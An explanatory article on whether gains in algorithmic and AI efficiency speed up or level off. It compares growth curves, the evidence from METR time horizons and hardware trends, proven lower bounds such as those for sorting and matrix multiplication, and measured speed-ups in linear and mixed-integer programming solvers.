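# Whether gains in algorithmic efficiency speed up or level off

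## What algorithmic efficiency is, and the growth curves in dispute

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a program needs to reach a fixed result. If a new procedure does the same job with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. These gains add to those from faster chips. Ordinary software has a long history of them, from sorting lists to solving large systems of equations, and in artificial intelligence (AI) they have greatly reduced the computation needed to train a model of a given ability.

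Researchers disagree about the curve these gains follow over time. Efficiency might grow by a steady percentage each year, or it might flatten as the good ideas run out. It might also grow by a rising percentage, which some people expect now that AI systems do part of the research that makes AI better. The choice of curve hardly affects a forecast for next year but largely determines one for ten years ahead. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, say they study the subject because capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and anyone who assesses future risks needs to know whether to expect an acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, once based its predictions on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes half the time. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*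 (2026), the group wrote that this method has a huge weakness, which is that people disagree about whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially, and this disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions".

### Efficiency and effective compute

Compute is the amount of computation used or available. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train the same AI language model as fast as possible on standardized hardware, changing only the training method. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 documented improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup. Because the hardware is the same, training time can be used as a measure of compute, so efficiency on this task has risen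 33-fold.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. One hour on the speedrun's machines now does what 33 hours did with the original program. Someone who also doubled the number of machines would have 66 times the effective compute.

For AI in general, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires. Multiplying efficiency by the amount of compute is accurate only if an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every model size. An essay from the research group Epoch AI points out that some improvements save much more on large training runs than on small ones, and that distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) reduces the compute needed for an existing level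 of capability without making a higher level possible. So a 33-fold gain in efficiency does not always raise capability as much as 33 times as many machines would.

Algorithmic efficiency is different from productivity and capability. A faster program gives the same answer with less compute. A more productive programmer finishes more work, but the resulting programs may run no faster. A more capable AI model does things that earlier models could not, perhaps only because its developer spent more on training. Gains in productivity and capability can also differ widely. METR examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while the company's own index of benchmark scores was rising 1.9 times as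 fast as before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has separate measurements for the inputs to research, the way researchers work, and the resulting models.

### The curves and their growth rates

Let A stand for efficiency, with A = 1 at the start of the record. The curves differ in their growth rate, g = (dA/dt)/A, which is the yearly change in A as a fraction of A.

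Exponential growth means that g is constant, so the doubling time, ln 2/g, is also constant, and A forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Popular writers often use "exponential" to mean little more than "fast", which has caused confusion. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes an exchange in which the researcher Ilkka Tuomi denied that trends in computing were exponential in the strict sense, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil replied as if Tuomi had called them linear.

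Growth is hyperexponential when g rises, which shortens the doubling time. Many sources call this "superexponential" growth. In one version, the double exponential, g grows exponentially, and A becomes very large but stays finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth, the more drastic kind, follows the formula g = kA^e, where k and e are positive constants (e is an ordinary exponent, not the number 2.718). Since dA/dt = kA^(1+e), the quantity A^(−e) falls in a straight line, by ek per year. It reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, at t = 1/(e k A₀^e), where A₀ is the starting value. With e = 1, A₀ = 1 and a starting growth rate of 10% a year, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, the next one and a quarter, and the endless series of doublings fits into ten years. Nothing physical can do this, so a hyperbolic formula can describe only a stretch of history and must fail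 before the date when A would become infinite. The usual reason for expecting e to be above zero is the research loop, in which better AI does more of the research that improves AI.

Saturation is growth that slows as it nears a ceiling, K. The best-known formula is the logistic, g = k(1 − A/K), which gives an S-curve that is nearly exponential at first, steepest at A = K/2, and then flat. Another formula, g = k(1 − ln A/ln K), puts the ceiling on a log scale. The two differ in how research gets harder. With K = 1,000, there is room for about ten doublings. Under the log-scale formula, each doubling lowers the growth rate by a tenth of its original value, as though each improvement were a little harder to find than the last, while under the logistic, research hardly gets harder until A is close to K.

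The table shows this for four curves, which all start at A = 1 with a growth rate that would double A in one year.

| Curve | Growth rate g | g when A reaches 10 | Years to reach 10 | A after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, e = 0.1 | kA^0.1 | 126% of k | 2.97 | about 135,000 |
| Exponential | k | 100% of k | 3.32 | 1,024 |
| Logistic, K = 1,000 | k(1 − A/K) | 99% of k | 3.34 | about 500 |
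| Log-scale ceiling, K = 1,000 | k(1 − ln A/ln K) | 67% of k | 4.04 | about 80 |

When efficiency has risen tenfold, after more than three years, the logistic growth rate has fallen by only 1% and the logistic curve is about five days behind the exponential. No real record of efficiency is precise enough to show so small a difference. For AI training, the error bars that Epoch AI collected range from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold gain per year. We can therefore learn almost nothing from early data like these about a logistic ceiling, or whether one exists.

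The log-scale ceiling is easier to detect. By A = 10, its growth rate has already fallen by a third, and it reaches that level more than eight months later than the exponential. But someone who does not know the true starting rate could fit a slightly slower exponential to the same few points and account for much of the delay. A slightly faster exponential can also fit the hyperbola for a while, but the hyperbola reaches infinity in year 14.

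### Saturated tests and stacked S-curves

A line on a chart can also flatten because the test has run out of hard questions, since a percentage score cannot exceed 100. The statistical model behind METR's time horizons illustrates this. In that model, the chance that an AI system solves a task is σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where h is the system's horizon, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, β is a constant for that system, and σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x), with e ≈ 2.718. If h doubles every seven months indefinitely and β stays the same, ln h rises linearly and the score on any fixed task follows an S-curve over time. The score levels off near 100 per cent even though h keeps doubling at the same rate.

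AI benchmarks have had this problem for years. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models learn to ace a test soon after its release, someone writes a harder one, and the new scores can't be compared with the old. METR designed the time horizon to avoid this problem, since a horizon has no upper limit, but METR's set of tasks does. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the tasks had become so easy for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that METR could only place its horizon somewhere between 5 and 66 hours.

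Showing that a technology is saturated requires an argument about the technology itself. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level routine that carries out arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. But that limit applies to only one component, and training an AI model involves many, some of which have improved by orders of magnitude.

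A single S-curve should be distinguished from a series of successive S-curves. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post by the investor Steve Jurvetson, argues that any one computing technology, such as the CMOS transistor, follows a long S-curve, while the long-run trend in computing continues as one technology replaces another. Rieber and the co-author note that processor clock speed, for example, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. The number of transistors per chip kept growing because manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip, and computations per dollar stayed on their exponential trend.

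Suppose successive technologies build on one another, and each multiplies performance by ten and then stops improving. If one matures every five years, total performance grows tenfold every five years, which is exponential growth even though each technology follows an S-curve. Growth becomes hyperexponential if the intervals shorten and slows if they lengthen. Individual technologies flatten in all three cases, so the overall trend depends on how quickly the next one arrives.

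Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proved a related result for a fixed stack of k logistic curves, multiplied together, with evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time, so its growth rate is k. The growth rate then falls by about one as each curve passes its midpoint, and the product is flat after the last. These steps are too gentle to notice in noisy data. Sustaining the early growth rate requires continually adding new curves.

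They applied the idea to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. METR had fitted an exponential to these data. Ge and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve, and its midpoint, the date after which growth slows, fell in June 2025. They then split progress into base ability and reasoning (the ability of newer models to work through a problem before answering), each with its own S-curve. This second model agreed with METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. The single logistic had a much smaller squared error than the exponential, but the comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the latest and longest horizons, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm.

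Later results have favoured the steeper curve. A logistic levels off at twice its midpoint height, and horizons were about an hour in March 2025, so the single logistic implied a ceiling of a few hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It used new and harder tasks, so its numbers do not continue the old series exactly, but the change of tasks cannot explain such a large difference. Ge and colleagues had not offered a forecast of their own. They aimed to show that the exponential forecast was fragile, and it turned out that such a forecast could be too low as well as too high.

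### Choosing a curve for a century of hardware

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, used much longer records. Their six data series cover the storage, transmission and processing of information, and five go back to the nineteenth century. Some measure raw performance and others measure performance for the money. The storage data run from punch cards to optical disks, and the processing data from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so each series is a stack of S-curves in the sense above. Nagy and colleagues kept only the data points that no earlier machine had matched.

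Earlier researchers had fitted straight lines to the logarithms of these data, which assumes exponential growth. They had also assumed that the errors at different dates were independent. Nagy and colleagues found that neither assumption held. They let the errors of neighbouring years resemble each other, and they replaced the straight line with a more flexible family of curves:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

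Here y is performance, and α, β and λ are constants to be fitted. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. Differentiating it gives a growth rate of βy^(−λ), which is the hyperbolic formula g = kA^e again, with k = β and e = −λ. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is negative and slows down if λ is positive. Testing whether λ is zero tests whether growth is exponential, and the result can reject exponential growth in either direction.

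λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, and doubling times shrank throughout the records. The fitted curves reach infinity at specific dates, but the margins of error are much too wide for those dates to be meaningful.

Nagy and colleagues then tried two other curves that also speed up: a pair of exponentials joined at a break, with the faster one second, and a double exponential. They compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The joined exponentials did better than the hyperbola on five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola on four, but the differences were too small to be decisive. The curves are almost identical over the period of the data but diverge widely when projected a few decades ahead. Even with a hundred years of records for most of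 the series, the data were far too weak to show which curve should replace the single exponential they had ruled out.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) later had the same difficulty identifying causes when they compared Moore's law with Wright's law in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. In the general form of Moore's law, costs fall exponentially with time, while in Wright's law they fall as cumulative production grows. The two laws predicted costs almost equally well because production had been growing exponentially. The distinction would matter if the effort behind a technology suddenly jumped, because progress would then speed up under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

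There are good reasons not to project an accelerating curve very far. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, recounts how in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population and projected an infinite population on the date in the title. In 1994, halfway to that date, the actual population was still ahead of the curve, even though population growth had already slowed in the 1960s, as Alexander (2019) explains in *1960*. The level of a quantity is the sum of all its past growth, so an early lead can take decades to disappear, and a change in the trend shows up much sooner in the growth rate g than in the level A. World output also accelerated and then slowed. In the estimates that *Hyperbolic growth* lists, its doubling time shrank from 1,000 years to 15 by 1975, but the next doubling took 20.

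Exponential trends in computer hardware have also been interrupted. In October 2011, the month after Nagy and colleagues published their paper, floods in Thailand destroyed several hard-drive factories. The cost of a gigabyte of disk storage had been falling exponentially for about 30 years, but Rieber and a co-author show that it then rose for a while and stayed comparatively flat afterward. Growth in the capacity of working memory (DRAM) chips had slowed earlier because the chips were difficult to make. Capacity per chip at first quadrupled every three years, then doubled every two years after 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

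Nagy and colleagues judged each curve in their 2011 study on the same data they had used to fit it, a weakness they acknowledged. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI applied a stricter test to four measures of AI capability. It fitted eight candidate curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each record and scored them on how well they predicted the later part, then repeated this with later dividing dates. On three of the four measures, curves that speed up beat a single straight line. Several of these curves did about equally well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

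## Proven limits on algorithms, and plateaus that turned out not to be limits

For some problems, a mathematical proof can show whether efficiency has a ceiling, which fitting curves to past data cannot do. Computer scientists describe an algorithm by its running time, the number of steps it takes as a function of its input size, n. They usually assume the worst possible input of each size and keep only the fastest-growing term. A program that needs 0.5(n² + n) steps has a running time of O(n²), meaning at most a constant times n² once n is large. A program that solves the same problem in n steps is about 500 times as efficient on an input of 1,000 items and about 500,000 times as efficient on a million, so the size of an improvement often depends on the size of the problem.

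Every known algorithm gives an upper bound on the steps a problem requires. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm, known or unknown, can use fewer than a stated number of steps. The notation Ω(n²) means at least a constant times n², where n is the size of the input. When the two bounds grow at the same rate, a better algorithm can reduce the number of steps only by a constant factor. Most problems have a trivial lower bound of about n steps, because a program must at least read its input. Any higher lower bound requires a further argument.

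### The floor under sorting

Suppose a program sorts n items only by comparing two at a time. The items could have arrived in any of n! orders (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the program must determine which. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. The program therefore needs 2^k ≥ n!, or k ≥ log₂(n!). Three items have six possible orders and two comparisons can distinguish only four, so some inputs require a third comparison. For large n, log₂(n!) is close to n log₂ n − 1.44n, which gives a lower bound of Ω(n log n) comparisons.

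In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) uses this argument to show that mergesort is optimal. Mergesort splits the list in half repeatedly, sorts the pieces and merges them. There are about log₂ n rounds of merging, and each takes at most n comparisons. For a million items, the lower bound is 18.49 million comparisons and mergesort never needs more than 18.95 million, so at most 2.5% is left to gain. Bubble sort, a simpler method that swaps neighbouring items, can need 500 billion. Switching from bubble sort to mergesort improved efficiency about 26,000-fold, and no later comparison-based method can improve on mergesort by a similar factor.

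The proof covers only programs that sort by comparing items. Counting sort, which works on whole numbers from a limited range, uses each number as the address of a counter and never compares two of them. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, say it takes about 4n steps, well below n log₂ n for a long list. A lower bound applies to a precisely defined problem and set of permitted operations, and a programmer can sometimes change one or the other.

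### Floors that rest on assumptions

Some lower bounds depend on a conjecture. The edit distance between two strings of letters is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other, and biologists use it to compare DNA sequences. An algorithm from 1968 finds it in O(n²) steps for strings of length n. In 2015 two teams proved that a much faster algorithm would also yield an algorithm for satisfiability fast enough to disprove the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables makes a logical formula true. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps, and the hypothesis is that no method is substantially faster in general.

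On October 26, 2026, the AI company OpenAI released a proof by one of its models that refutes the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* reports. The strong version implies the weak one, so both are false and the 2015 bound is no longer supported. The proof doesn't provide a faster edit-distance algorithm, but whether one exists is an open question again. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, had long said he did not believe the strong hypothesis, partly because related problems had turned out to have faster algorithms.

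### A survey of 113 problems

Sorting is an unusually tidy case. To see how algorithms improve more generally, Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families, each containing all the algorithms that find exact solutions to the same problem. They calculated each family's average yearly gain and compared it with the gain in chip performance.

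Just under half of the families had hardly improved, even for very large inputs. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. In those families someone had typically replaced an exponential running time, such as 2^n, with a polynomial one, such as n³. For n = 100, that reduces about 10³⁰ steps to a million. The comparison with hardware depended heavily on the size of the problem:

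| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family beat hardware only on inputs of about a trillion items.

These yearly averages don't show how the gains arrived. The maximum subarray problem is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers. The first solution, in 1977, took O(n³) steps. Within five years researchers had cut this to n², then n log n, then n. At n = 1,000,000 the total gain is a trillion-fold, compared with about 30,000-fold from hardware over 30 years, as Jayson Lynch of MIT explained to the Computing Community Consortium (2024). Since any program must read the whole list, the running time can never again improve by more than a constant factor. Progress on this problem came in a few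 quick jumps followed by a permanent plateau, which neither an exponential nor a hyperbola fits well.

Progress across the surveyed algorithm families has also slowed. In the 1970s, researchers improved algorithms for about a third of the families that then existed, but in the 2010s they did so for only 7%. Sherry and Thompson suggested that some algorithms may already have been optimal, that the easy ideas may have run out, or that researchers may have moved to approximate methods. Liu checked the first explanation by collecting lower bounds for 113 families based on the same survey. In 64% of them, the best algorithm already matched the lower bound, and in another 15% the gap was smaller than a factor of n.

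That is good evidence that much of the slowdown comes from problems whose algorithms are already optimal, though the 64% is probably somewhat high. Liu counted edit distance as optimal, along with a large group of problems whose lower bounds depend on the unproven conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that they have no polynomial-time algorithm. A later paper from the same research group puts the optimal share at around half. Textbooks also favour problems that people have studied for decades. For many of the non-optimal families, including matrix multiplication, Liu listed only the trivial lower bound. A plateau in such a family could mean either that no better algorithm exists or that nobody has found one.

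### Accepting approximate answers

A limit on how fast an algorithm can find exact answers may not apply to approximate ones. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Solving one case with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

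Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, found that gains from approximation are large but uncommon. Only about 20% of 118 textbook problems had benefited. Among the problems whose exact algorithms take more than polynomial time, between a quarter and a third had polynomial-time approximations. The share of all problems solvable in linear time, O(n), rose from 35% to 43%. Half of the problems had no approximation algorithms, in some cases because a yes-or-no answer can't be approximated.

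Li and colleagues found that progress on exact algorithms peaked in the 1970s and progress on parallel algorithms, which divide the work among many processors, peaked in the 1980s, while progress on approximation was still growing. This timing resembles the successive S-curves of computer hardware, but the later advances applied to fewer problems or gave a different kind of benefit. Parallel algorithms, for example, save time without reducing the total computation.

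They also noted that a neural network of fixed size performs a limited number of calculations, so it can only approximate the answers to many problems. They cautiously inferred that few of these approximations will come with guarantees, if textbook problems are representative. This is a reasonable point about reliability, but guarantees concern the worst case, and real inputs are often easier. Williams points out that programs routinely solve satisfiability problems in practice, even though he knew of no method significantly faster than 2^n in the worst case.

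### Matrix multiplication, from 3 to 9/4

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and programs for graphics, scientific simulation and AI spend much of their time multiplying matrices. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices computes each of the n² entries of the result as a sum of n products, so it takes n³ multiplications. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) reports that in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen tried to prove that two 2-by-2 matrices require at least eight multiplications, and failed because seven are enough.

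Let the first matrix have rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second have rows (e, f) and (g, h). The top-right entry of their product is af + bh, which takes two multiplications. Strassen's method computes it as a(f − h) + (a + b)h, which also takes two, but the method can reuse (a + b)h in the top-left entry. By reusing products this way, it computes the whole matrix with seven multiplications instead of eight, though it uses more additions.

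The letters in Strassen's formulas can also stand for blocks of numbers, because the formulas never swap the order of the factors in a product. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so it needs 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Each doubling of n multiplies the count by seven rather than eight, so the total grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. For n = 1,024, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives a drop from 1,074 million multiplications to 282 million. Adding two matrices takes only n² steps, so the extra additions do not change the exponent.

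Researchers call the best achievable exponent for matrix multiplication ω. By 1987 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.376, and it has hardly fallen since. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), François Le Gall, a computer scientist who worked on the problem, described the later gains as small and extremely difficult to obtain. The table gives n^ω for matrices with a million rows and columns, ignoring constant factors.

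| Upper bound on ω | Reached | Steps at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | school method | 10¹⁸ |
| 2.807 | 1969 | 7.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2.376 | 1987 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2.371177 | 2026, before October | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2.25 | October 2026 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |

The first 18 years of work after Strassen reduced the count almost 400-fold, and the next 39 years reduced it by about 6%. A saturating curve fitted to this record in 2025 would have put the limit very close to the existing algorithms.

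Specialists had reasons to doubt that. Many expected ω to be 2, the lowest possible value, since the result has n² entries. They had also proved limits on their main technique, the laser method. *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, recorded in August 2026 that even broad generalisations of the method could not get below about 2.3078. That limit did not apply to other ways of designing algorithms.

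In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by an AI model that ω is at most 9/4. The proof starts from polynomial multiplication, which can be done with surprisingly few multiplications of numbers. Multiplying two polynomials with p coefficients each term by term takes p² multiplications. But their product has only 2p − 1 coefficients, which can be recovered from its values at 2p − 1 points, and each value takes one multiplication. The model found a way to turn these polynomial multiplications into matrix multiplications.

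*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) gives a short version of the final step. The volume of a matrix multiplication is the number of products the school method would need, which is n³ for square matrices. Since an n-by-n matrix multiplication takes about n^ω multiplications, r multiplications can yield a volume of at most about r^(3/ω). Multiplying the two polynomials takes 2p − 1 multiplications, and the conversion yields a volume of at least p^(4/3), so p^(4/3) ≤ (2p − 1)^(3/ω) for every p. This can hold for very large p only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which means ω ≤ 9/4.

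Outside mathematicians soon had their own proofs. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) both extended the result from complex numbers to every field (any number system with the usual four operations). Amanov and colleagues also showed that the ingredients of the proof could not give a bound below 9/4.

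This barrier, unlike the laser method's, matched the actual lower limit. On November 24, OpenAI released a second proof by a model, showing that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the proof checker Lean has verified the exponent. The result contradicts a September preprint in which the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claimed an exponent of 2.

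The argument relies on a seemingly unrelated problem, checking a list for duplicates with a Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates). The model showed that if matrices could be multiplied with an exponent below 9/4, many of these circuits could be compressed into a single smaller one. Repeating the compression would eventually give a circuit smaller than the proven minimum for checking lists. That minimum, also a new result, is at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a, whereas all earlier bounds for comparable problems on general Boolean circuits had grown only in proportion to n, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains. Williams told New Scientist that researchers had regarded the subject as essentially a black hole since the early 1970s. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026)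 reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University thinks this step may matter more than the theorem about matrices.

The record of matrix multiplication therefore contains two plateaus with different causes. The one at 2.37 was a limit of human effort. The October proof needed new ideas, but it combined them with a theory Strassen published in the 1980s and with polynomial interpolation, which is much older. The plateau at 9/4 is permanent, so no research, by people or by AI, can obtain the further factor of 32 that an exponent of 2 would have saved at n = 1,000,000. Before the proofs, no one could have told from the history of the exponent where the real limit was.

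The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, had a similar plateau. Since the 1960s, the standard method has taken about N log N operations for N samples. In November, a second OpenAI paper reduced the power on the logarithm from 1 to any value above one-half, and proved that it cannot fall below one-half. For a million samples, the standard method takes about 4.5 times as many operations as that limit, ignoring constant factors.

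### Theoretical and practical speed

Lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 5 at n = 1,000,000, since 10^(6 × 0.12) ≈ 5.2. Constant factors could easily cancel this saving. If the new method's constant factor were ten times larger, it would be faster only for matrices with more than around 180 million rows and columns, which have more than 10¹⁶ entries each.

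The earlier record-holding algorithms also had this problem. Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors, because their constants are so large. OpenAI's October proof does not construct an algorithm, as *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives one, an explicit recursive method whose exponent comes as close to 9/4 as desired. Even so, the fivefold saving is measured against algorithms that nobody runs. To be useful, a new method has to beat the school method or Strassen's. A method with an exponent near 9/4 could have a constant about 2,000 times Strassen's at n = 1,000,000 and still need no more multiplications, but only about 50 times Strassen's at n = 1,024.

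Matrix multiplication seems to be unusual in this respect. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the actual step counts of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the algorithm families they studied and found almost no systematic growth in the constants. They cautioned that the most complicated algorithms are also the hardest to count, so the other 35% may include more cases like matrix multiplication.

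The new lower bound also leaves room for improvement at ordinary matrix sizes. OpenAI's November paper gives a lower bound for each n of half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 1,024 that is about 3 million, while Strassen's method uses 282 million. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method uses.

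## How much faster working programs have become

An airline scheduling its aircraft cares less about a program's worst case on enormous inputs than about how long the program takes on this week's schedule. The cleanest way to measure progress in practical speed is to run an old and a new version of a program on the same computer and the same problems, so that the ratio of their running times reflects only the software. If the new version, released T years later, is s times as fast, efficiency has doubled on average every T/log₂ s years.

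Speed-ups vary widely between problems, so researchers usually take the geometric mean. If one problem is solved 100 times as fast and another no faster than before, the geometric mean is 10, while the ordinary average is about 50.

### Linear programming

A linear program is the planning problem of finding quantities x that minimise a cost cᵀx, subject to equations Ax = b and upper and lower limits on each quantity. Each equation is a constraint, such as the supply of a raw material. The classic solution method, the simplex algorithm of 1947, moves from corner to corner of the region of permitted plans, lowering the cost as it goes.

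This software kept improving after the mid-1980s, when many people believed it had gone about as far as it could, according to Bixby (2017) in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. Researchers developed barrier methods, which move through the interior of the region instead of following its edges, and the simplex algorithm unexpectedly kept pace with them. Robert Bixby co-founded the company behind CPLEX, a commercial solver first sold in the late 1980s, and later its competitor Gurobi.

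Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, describes an airline problem with 4,420 constraints. The first version of CPLEX worked on it for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer and got stuck. A later version offered several methods. On a single workstation, the original form of simplex took 27,765 seconds, a barrier method 1,400, and a redesigned simplex 273, so the choice of algorithm alone changed the running time by a factor of 100.

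The most famous figure in this field, which is larger still, appears in *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. The report cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel on a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. It attributes a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. Programmers like to quote this passage, as brianpeiris does in *Algorithms Rule Performance*.

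Bixby's slides appear to show the experiment behind the 82-year figure. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, with a problem of 401,640 constraints, and it finished after 29.8 days. The 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, so the 2003 version was about 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 one. The 82-year figure seems to be an extrapolation, since 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 is about 82 years. Efficiency on this problem doubled about once a year both before and after 1997. But this is only one problem, and Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thought it very likely that someone had picked it to show a large speed-up.

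Bixby's broader estimate for linear programming is that algorithms became 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, doubling in speed about every 1.4 years, while machines became 1,600 times faster. He reports no significant algorithmic improvement between 2004 and about 2015, followed by a roughly threefold gain on large problems by 2022.

A more independent test also showed that the pace fell. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran three commercial solvers from around 2001 and five from around 2020 on one modern PC. For each problem, they compared the fastest old result with the fastest new one. Linear programs ran about nine times as fast, a doubling every six years or so. Often the best available choice had improved even though no single algorithm in a given solver had.

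To measure how much hardware alone contributed, they also ran an unchanged program on the modern PC and on a Pentium III from the start of the period. The modern PC was about 20 times as fast, or about 10 times when its other cores were busy.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some quantities, such as the number of warehouses to open, must be whole numbers, which makes it much harder to solve. The usual method, branch and bound, first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the linear program. If x must be whole but the answer gives x = 3.5, the solver splits the problem into one part with x ≤ 3 and one with x ≥ 4, and repeats the process on each. It discards any part whose linear-program solution is worse than a whole-number solution it has already found. The parts form a tree, and the running time depends largely on how many of its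 nodes the solver must visit.

Most of the progress has come from visiting fewer nodes. On a supply-chain problem in Bixby's slides, the 1997 version of CPLEX visited 489,870 nodes and the 2007 version visited 12. One reason is cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional answers but no whole-number ones. Mathematicians had been publishing work on cutting planes since the 1950s, but commercial solvers made little use of it until 1998, when CPLEX's developers worked through what Bixby calls the theoretical backlog.

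Bixby reports that CPLEX became 29,530 times as fast between 1991 and 2007 on a library of 1,852 real problems. He reports a further 43-fold speedup by 2017 for Gurobi, which started out level with CPLEX in 2009. He puts the combined speedup at more than 1.3 million-fold, or 1.8-fold a year.

Yet Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the same two CPLEX versions, from 1991 and 2007, and found a mean speed-up of only 67.9. The doubling time is 1.1 years by Bixby's figure and 2.6 by Lodi's. The difference probably comes from how each handled the problems that the old version could not finish. Bixby multiplied together the gains from each version to the next. Lodi compared the first version directly with the last and stopped every run after 30,000 seconds. The old version solved 15% of the problems within that limit, and the new one solved 67%. How long the old version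 would have taken on the other 85% is unknown, and counting each of those runs as 30,000 seconds limits the measured speed-up.

Koch and colleagues showed how much freedom this leaves. On one standard set of 240 problems, they could produce almost any speed-up they liked:

| How they counted unfinished runs | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1-hour limit, unfinished runs count as 1 hour | 37 |
| 24-hour limit, unfinished runs count as 24 hours | 335 |
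| 24-hour limit, unfinished runs count as 240 hours | 1,647 |
| 24-hour limit, unfinished runs count as 2,400 hours | 8,125 |

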